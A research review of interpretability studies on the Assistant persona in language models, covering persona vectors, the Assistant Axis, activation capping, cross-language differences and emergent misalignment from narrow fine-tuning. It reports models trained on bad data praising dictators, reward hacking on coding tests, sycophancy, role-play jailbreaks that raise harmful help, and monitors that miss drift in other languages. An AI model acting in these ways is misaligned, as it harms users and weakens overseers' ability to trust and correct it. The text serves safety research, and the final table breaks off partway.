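The method for finding such representations comes from work on single traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in the residual stream that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract them. Experimenters write some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, then have the model answer the same questions under both. A second model scores the answers, and the experimenters keep only those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers, taken over the answer tokens. Refusal directions are usually computed from activations at the end of the prompt instead.

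Persona vectors can still work after a large change of framing. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B's early checkpoints using third-person passages about a character called Alex. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining still steered the finished chat model, which answers in its own voice. Here too, directions kept their causal role even though the cosine similarity was low, at only about 0.3 between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining. Humour, however, had barely emerged as a trait by the end of pretraining.

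### 275 roles and one main axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from traits to whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt. Each of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, played it partly while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. A *role vector* is the average activation over a role's answers in one of these categories.

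Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Different models' activations have different coordinates, so a direction in Gemma can't be compared with one in Llama by cosine. They instead compared how the roles line up along each component. The first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants, and its correlation between any two models was above 0.92. The second was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less so in Gemma (below 0.61). The third correlated at only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and neither model's had much in common with Gemma's.

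The default Assistant lies at one end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components it lies between 27% and 50% of the way in, so the Assistant is an extreme character in only one respect. To measure that respect directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from the average default activation:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

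This is the *Assistant Axis*. The sum includes only fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

The agreement comes partly from the design of the component analysis, which included many roles twice, once fully played and once with the model still calling itself an AI. That alone would make closeness to the Assistant a major source of variation, but it can't explain why the models order the roles so similarly.

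Steering along the axis also changes the models' behaviour. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, its answer without steering was that Alibaba had developed it, but its response when steered away from the Assistant end was that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

Much of this structure seems to predate assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through the base version of Gemma, the components were nearly identical. Because the chat model had written the text, this shows that the base model registers the differences between the characters, but not that it would produce them. Steering gives more informative evidence. When steered towards the Assistant end, the base versions of Gemma and Llama more often completed "My job is to" with the work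 of a therapist or consultant and less often with a religious purpose. The Assistant appears to build on helpful human characters already in the base model, with the idea of being an AI added later.

### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves a model away from its default character. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, a shift the researchers call *persona drift*.

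Drift along the axis depends more on the latest message than on slow accumulation. From a numerical summary of a user's message alone, a regression predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous answer poorly ($R^2$ about 0.10). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away from the assistant character. The regression pooled all four subjects, so some of the high $R^2$ must come from telling coding conversations from therapy.

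The movement is reversible. In one case study, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, and its projection began far from the Assistant end. The projection returned to the normal range after the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but after this shift it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

Position on the axis predicts harmful answers moderately well. Lu and colleagues put a model into a role with an unrelated first question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Over 2,750 openings, the first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but roles far from it could differ in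 harmfulness. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far away, and the demon was more harmful.

### Limiting the drift

*Activation capping* puts a floor under the projection. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the floor, it changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2 and the formula adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5. The formula leaves a projection of 7 unchanged, whereas steering would shift both projections.

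Lu and colleagues applied the floor at eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They tested it on prompts that assign the model a harmful character, which had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The floor cut that rate by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the reported reduction is probably somewhat too high.

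Capping also helped in replayed conversations that had gone wrong without any attack. Qwen had encouraged a user's growing delusion about awakening an AI, but hedged when capped. Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but when capped it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The users were simulated, and none of the models was a reasoning model or among the most capable of its time.

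Keeping a model near the Assistant end doesn't control every part of its character. In *Social Priors* (2026), versions of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on different descriptions of AI users all moved away from the Assistant end. Capping that movement didn't change how much they endorsed what they had learned from those descriptions.

### Does the axis point the same way in other languages?

All of these measurements were in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B. They machine-translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and kept only answers in which the model fully played the role. The smaller sample was adequate for English, where its axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original.

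The other 30 axes had cosines with the English one from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate extractions in English agreed at 0.969, and two in Swahili at 0.886. If the errors in the estimates are independent, dividing by the geometric mean of those two figures corrects for noise:

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

So sampling noise accounts for very little of the difference between Swahili and English.

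The table groups the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl. The distances in the last column are fractions of the typical length of an activation and come from only two or three languages per group.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with English axis | Role answers fully in character | Distance from default to harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% | 0.080 |
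| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% | 0.072 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% | 0.057 |

The relation between web share and cosine was unchanged when Yoo and colleagues used all the role answers, not only those the judge rated fully in character. It therefore doesn't seem to arise from the falling share of answers fully in character, which could have made the axis worse. Tokenization explains part of it, since languages that the model splits into more tokens had lower cosines, but web share still predicted the cosine after controlling for this. The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. No human checked the translations, so poorer translation into the rarer languages could also contribute.

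The two ends of the axis still have similar content in most languages. Yoo and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the Assistant end was a plural noun for something offered or prescribed, usually "recommendations" or "policies".

Chinese was the exception. Its axis had a cosine of 0.62 with the English one and averaged 0.51 with the other languages, which averaged 0.79 among themselves. Scarce text can't explain this difference. The default and role-playing states still lay further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, and Yoo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training on politically sensitive subjects gave its Chinese-speaking Assistant an extra rule-following component.

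### Does the same position mean the same thing?

Even if two languages had parallel axes, the same projection could mean different things in each, just as harm scores can be lower overall in one language than in another. A projection that is normal in Swahili might indicate that the model is halfway out of character in English.

Yoo and colleagues projected each language's default state onto the English axis and compared it with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for capping. English was above the floor, and all 30 other languages were below it. Languages with less web text were generally further below. Capping calibrated on English would therefore alter ordinary answers in those 30 languages.

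Lu and colleagues' floor lies close to the average English default, so a language needs to differ only slightly to fall below it. This makes the count of 30 weaker evidence than the trend across languages. Even the trend doesn't show that the Assistant character is weaker in Swahili. Changing the language shifts activations in many directions at once, and some of that shift could fall along the English axis without reflecting a change in character. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar effect for the harm direction when they added tools.

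Measuring distances within each language avoids this problem, since a shift common to all Swahili answers cancels out. The last column of the table gives these distances for harmful answers that the model produced under a role-playing attack. In the languages with the least text, these answers lay closer to the default state, so the failure came with a smaller movement along the English axis. This is partly because the gap between default and role-playing states along the English axis equals the length of a language's own axis times its cosine with the English one, and both tend to be smaller in these languages. In Chinese, the axis is 28.3 units long and its cosine with the English axis is 0.62, so the gap along the English axis is about 17.5 units, compared with 23.2 for English itself. A monitor that reads only the English axis would miss some of what separates the Assistant from other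 characters in Chinese.

### Steering with an English axis

The English axis still has much of the intended effect in other languages. Yoo and colleagues combined an attack that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear harmful help 51% of the time. Strong steering towards the Assistant end lowered this to 23%. The difference between using a language's own axis and the English one was statistically clear at only one steering strength, where it was at most about two percentage points.

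Steering away from the Assistant end raised harmful help by only about 7 points, to 58%. Using a language's own axis instead of the English one added an average of 2.1 points, which is small beside the 28-point fall in the other direction but a sizeable part of the 7-point rise. For making the model safer, the English axis was nearly as good as the local ones. One would expect this if the axes share a component that governs whether the model stays in character and the rest of each axis is specific to its language. Because these results are averages over nine languages, the English axis could still work badly in one of them.

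For single traits, Yoo and colleagues cite Kim and Kang (2026), who found that persona vectors for evil transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. Ivanova's refusal directions had the same asymmetry. Both results may be due to too few examples of the behaviour in low-resource languages.

### Do the effects of a persona prompt carry over?

A shared axis wouldn't guarantee that a persona changes behaviour in the same way everywhere. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this for descriptions of people. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as a person's tolerance of risk, and measured how far the odds of choosing one answer over another moved. They did this before and after post-training in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If $x$ is the effect before training,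 they predicted the effect afterwards as

$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

where the *gain* $g$ is 2 if training doubles the effect. The gain could be the same for all attributes or different for each attribute and type of task.

In six of the seven pairs, separate gains learned from 181 questions predicted answers to 45 new questions better than a single gain did, though the improvement was robust only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. But when the pattern of gains from one model was applied to another, with only its overall strength adjusted, it predicted worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 transfers.

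How well the gains transferred between prompts for the same model depended on what changed. When the prompt was reworded, learning new gains worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old pattern of gains remained useful in four of the six when only the worked examples changed, and often when the country mentioned changed.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also found that similar-looking numbers were a poor guide to transfer. The gains before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 when the researchers left in their shared average, and 0.15 to 0.63 when they subtracted it. For example, the gains (1.9, 2.0, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.0, 1.9) have a cosine of 0.997 because all the numbers are near 2, yet they rank the attributes in opposite orders.

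Language and persona can also affect a model's advice differently. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. For each of 12 non-English languages, the models either answered a translated question in that language or answered the English question in English as a "native speaker" of that language. If writing in Korean simply cued the model to play a Korean, the two conditions should produce much the same advice.

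Giving a model a native-speaker persona produced different advice from prompting it in the native language. The persona's answers used more friendly and supportive words, but they were less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings, and less helpful in planning what to do. Some of the stylistic difference could come from translation, because Won and Hu translated the native-language answers back into English before scoring them. Translation is less likely to explain the results of a separate test, in which the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, or redirecting the conflict. Models given the persona chose confrontation more often and redirection less often. The study didn't compare the answers with real speakers' advice, so it doesn't show whether either method resembles what they would say.

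### One character or several?

Different personas seem to share a representation of preference even when their preferences conflict. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe to predict how much the default Assistant favoured each one. They then gave the model other personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). When they applied the same probe to activations under the evil persona, its predictions correlated positively with that persona's preferences (0.24). If the probe had tracked only the Assistant's preferences, this correlation would have been negative.

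Steering with the same direction moved how often six personas chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%. So the model appears to have a common scale for how attractive a task is, but each persona places tasks differently on it. The personas share this scale only partly, since each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on, and Gilg and colleagues found no fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas.

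In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B's default Assistant with four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. After filtering, the Assistant shared 24 to 44 features with the roles at each of three layers, and between one and seven with the stories. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. They conclude that a role is the Assistant with additions, whereas a story character lacks the Assistant's core.

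The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Many of the prompts for the Assistant and the roles were identical apart from the sentence assigning the role, so some overlap was inevitable. The story prompts contained no upset user to comfort, which could explain why features for comforting were absent. Danilov and colleagues also identified features that are active when the model speaks as an immersed character. Suppressing these features made the model sound like the Assistant describing or attempting the part. One of them was active in 4% of ordinary Assistant samples, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. This fits the drift Lu and colleagues saw with distressed users.

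The Assistant character may also affect how a model predicts the user's turns. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless and a harmful task, cut off just before the result. Base models gave the two results roughly equal probability. Qwen2.5-14B's chat version gave an 83% probability to the result that led to the harmless task, though Llama-3.1-8B's gave only 54%. Nguyen notes that this could mean either that the character affects how the model represents the user or that training has biased the model's predictions in general.

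In English, the evidence fits a single default character that shifts with context better than it fits several separate characters. A few how-to questions can bring a model back from a harmful role, and roles keep many of the Assistant's features. Across languages, the character has a common core, but the differences are large enough that a position measured in English can't be assumed to hold in other languages. Most of the versions in other languages look like weaker or partly rotated forms of the English one. Qwen's Chinese-speaking Assistant is the best candidate for a distinct character, because it is strongly separated from role-play but along a noticeably different direction from the English one.

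## Why can training on one narrow task change a model's character everywhere?

A conversation can move a model away from its default character for a few turns, and an ordinary question can bring it back. Training changes the weights, so its effects last. They can also extend far beyond the subject of the training examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

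Most of the model's answers stayed normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training requests said the code was for a security course, although the code was nearly identical.

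That control suggests that training may change the model's picture of who is answering, and so change its answers on every subject. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, unlike a teacher who shows the same hole to a class. Alternatively, the weight changes that help the model write insecure code may happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the control's result in Qwen2.5-14B, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The result may therefore depend on the model.

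### How a shared feature would spread a change

A toy model shows what a shared persona feature would do. Let the tendency to behave badly in context $c$ be

$$z_c = a_c + k_c\,s$$

where $a_c$ affects only that context, $s$ is the strength of a persona feature that every context uses, and $k_c$ is how much context $c$ depends on it. Now train the model to behave badly in context 1. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on $z_1$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

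$$\Delta a_1 = \eta, \qquad \Delta s = \eta k_1, \qquad \Delta z_1 = \eta(1 + k_1^2), \qquad \Delta z_c = \eta k_1 k_c$$

If every context has $k = 2$, the tendency in other contexts rises four fifths as much as in the training context. If every context has $k = 0.5$, it rises only a fifth as much. Holding $s$ fixed during training would stop the spread and still let the model learn the narrow task through $a_1$. The same calculation applies whether the trained behaviour is good or bad.

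### Features that steer in both directions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance made it broadly misaligned, just as training on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

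They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, they measured how much its average activity changed on 44 test prompts. They took 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the original model along each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chat model to play an unrestricted persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

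More than one feature was involved in bad character, though. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, and different training sets made different combinations of the ten features more active. Models trained on obviously wrong advice, for example, had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers.

Reversing the effect took little training. After 35 small steps on secure code, 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The toy model predicts this, because training in another context lowers $s$ but doesn't change $a_1$.

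*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which models given later harmless training no longer showed emergent misalignment on general tests, but still showed it on prompts resembling the original training data. A good score on general questions can therefore hide remaining misalignment.

Similar features exist in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They compared each model with a copy trained on good answers in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the subject alone. Training on the harmful answers made features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and "uncensored" personas more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity less active.

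Steering Gemma 3 27B along one of these features made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But only a fifth of the features the researchers selected could induce misalignment, and how much a feature had changed in training did not predict how well it worked.

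### Do different bad examples cause the same change?

If narrow training works through a shared feature, models trained separately on different bad examples should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. They computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. As Wang and colleagues recount, adding this direction made an aligned model misbehave, and ablating it made many misaligned models behave better. The directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

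Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the likeness extends to attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each one pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five with the original model's output cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, 51% to 13% in the financial one and 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from one small model.

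All three training sets also consisted of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared more varied sets in two larger models, and the agreement did not hold. Its "tastes" dataset gives the assistant unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine of misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
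| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The medical advice written as code is the most informative case because only the format changed. Across the models and datasets where Li and colleagues varied the format, the code versions also produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. So the framing of the training data affects both the size of the change and its direction inside the model.

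The results of interventions were consistent with the cosines. In the medical version of Olmo, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. This rules out a single direction that works for every kind of bad training, but the directions may still share a component, because a low cosine doesn't mean they have nothing in common and a direction learned from a code-trained model may partly encode the difference between code and prose.

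Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between this distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

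They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. The results are evidence against a persona that affects all prompts equally, but they are compatible with a shared feature that affects some prompts more than others, as when $k_c$ varies in the toy model.

### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Most of these studies found their features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the training might have created the features. Nadaf instead looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a careful speaker. The words of the answer were identical, so differences in the activations had to come from who was supposed to be speaking.

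Nadaf did this in four domains, including medicine and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. This gives every domain a four-dimensional *subspace* of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

that is, the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$, divided by four. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces would average $4/5120$, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513.

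The persona subspaces overlap more than 600 times as much as chance would predict, but chance is a low bar for directions taken from real text. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.80. A better reason to take the persona subspaces seriously is that the core they share overlaps only 0.18 with the core shared by the style subspaces.

The main evidence comes from interventions. After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. In the model without this fine-tuning, adding the persona subspace in increasing doses raised the rate from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size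 had no effect.

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated much less of the misalignment (36%). The fine-tuned model may also express its bad character in ways that don't depend on the subspace, or the later intervention may be weaker.

Blocking the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The share of its answers that followed the bad-advice training fell from 90% to zero. The toy model can still learn the task when the shared feature is held fixed, so Nadaf may have blocked something broader, such as the ability to speak as any reckless character. The measurement is also partly circular because the same judge's alignment score determines both results. Anything that makes all answers look more aligned will also make the narrow task look unlearned.

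These results all come from one model that had already been through assistant training, so they don't show whether the subspace formed during pretraining. The subspace is fairly close to the Assistant Axis, with a mean cosine of 0.565, but blocking only the part perpendicular to that axis worked just as well.

### Blocking the spread but keeping the task

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to separating the two. They found 20 sparse autoencoder features that controlled misalignment in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad financial advice. They then trained new copies with a penalty on those features. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

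$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; f_k - f_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's activity in the model during training and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature above its original level. A mirrored term covers the features that fall.

Penalising the features from finance also worked in six other domains. At a high penalty, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task (giving bad advice or writing vulnerable code) fell by only about 4%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features did not have this benefit. A model can evidently learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming misaligned in general.

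With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the original model's activations into the penalised layer as the model wrote, the misalignment disappeared again, so it had come back through that layer or earlier ones. They then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. The 20 features therefore carried much of the shared change at first, but other features could also carry it.

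### Where the bad characters come from

If models have these persona features before fine-tuning, they probably learned them from ordinary text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features that can induce misalignment. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and a lot of sarcastic or mocking commentary. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so this search can't show which texts created the features.

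The researchers then cleaned up these documents, paired them with suitable user questions, and fine-tuned models on them. This produced few misaligned answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When another language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on those made up to 10.4% of answers misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. In the model that reached 10.4%, training on question-and-answer pairs made the same way from random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

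Both the villainous content and the way the answers are written thus contribute to the effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that it does so more efficiently when the training text is written like an assistant's answer. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that code formats have a weaker effect. The study doesn't show whether the structure of the answers or some other property of machine-written text is responsible.

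### When a change spreads and when it stays local

A theory of shared personas should also predict when the effects of training will not spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's default persona influences its behaviour even when a system prompt sets a different, local one. On this account, training should change the shared persona and spread widely if the system prompt leaves the model close to its default, but should change mostly the local persona if the prompt takes the model far from it. In the toy model, closeness to the default corresponds to a large $k_1$.

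To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, shortening their reasoning, agreeing with users' wrong solutions (sycophancy), and cheating on coding tests (reward hacking). They trained each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Their measure of *narrowness* is

$$\Delta = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

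so a behaviour that spreads fully has a narrowness near zero. Before training, they also averaged the model's activations on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, and measured the cosine distance from the average with no system prompt.

The farther a training prompt moved the model from its default, the less the trained behaviour spread to other contexts. Behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly. The mean correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of the behaviour was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. (The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity", but the results concern distance.)

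In tests on goblins and reward hacking, Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to restore the untrained model's activations at selected tokens. Behaviours that had stayed narrow depended more on the tokens around the system prompt, while those that had spread depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every context.

The correlation could also arise without the model representing any persona, because an unusual system prompt is an easy cue and a model could learn to mention goblins only when it sees that cue. The researchers therefore changed the distance directly. They first trained Qwen3-4B to answer under one system prompt, "Playful Mentor", as it would under another prompt or none, and then trained the target behaviour under Playful Mentor.

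| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful Mentor made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful Mentor made to match "Angel" | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Two unrelated prompts made to match | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

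Moving the prompt closest to the default made all three behaviours spread the most. However, the effect on goblins was modest, and sycophancy spread more widely even after the unrelated training. The first stage also taught the model to answer as if the system prompt weren't there, which alone could make later behaviour depend less on that prompt.

Better evidence for a shared default comes from penalizing changes to it during training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to cheat under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with a penalty for any change in its answers when it had no system prompt. Without the penalty, the model cheated about 69% of the time under both the training prompt and other system prompts. With the penalty, it cheated 74% of the time under the training prompt but only 11% under the others, although the penalty did not cover those prompts.

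These experiments follow one behaviour across prompts. In emergent misalignment, training on one behaviour produces different ones, so the persona hierarchy model hasn't yet been tested directly on it. Zhao and colleagues also haven't tried contexts such as another language or a long conversation, where distance from the default is harder to define.

### Good changes spread too

Good behaviour could also spread under these accounts. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating unrelated to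 health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

A model trained on conversations from many fields also improved broadly, but this improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. The many-field model refused more often on the alignment tests (24% of answers, compared with 13%), but it also scored better where neither model refused.

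*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning models on safe answers about harassment and illegal activity alone also made them safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data.

Neither result shows that good and bad training act on the same internal features. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated (mean rank correlation 0.11). That is more than chance, but far lower than expected if a single trait determined all the scores.

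The two kinds of change interact. Jagadeesh and colleagues later fine-tuned the many-field model on bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its score on a test of general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the beneficial training. The comparison model had not been through this reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.

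## Does a shared representation predict that behaviour will hold?

If one shared feature can change a model's character in everything it does, a shared representation might also make good behaviour in one framing extend to others. Developers could then compare a model's activations in a new language or with a new tool to its activations in English chat and, where the two were similar, expect the model to keep refusing what it refused before.

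A testable version of the idea is that, across models or framings, greater internal similarity goes with smaller changes in behaviour. For example, a model whose harm direction hardly moves between chat and tool use should lose few of its refusals, and models whose direction moves further should lose more.

### Rank correlations from two tool-use studies

Figures from two studies allow a rough test. For eight models, Rodríguez and colleagues report the cosine between the chat and tool harm directions, and the relative fall in the refusal rate when the user asked for a tool call. For five models, Gupta and colleagues report a similar cosine and the conditioned divergence, which is the percentage of requests the model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools. Neither study correlates its two measures, so the correlations here are new calculations from the published figures. Rank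 1 is the lowest value in a column.

| Model (Rodríguez and colleagues) | Cosine | Rank | Relative fall in refusal (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 8 | 20.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 7 | 69.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 6 | 44.7 | 6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.47 | 5 | 37.4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 4 | 31.9 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 3 | 16.5 | 1 |
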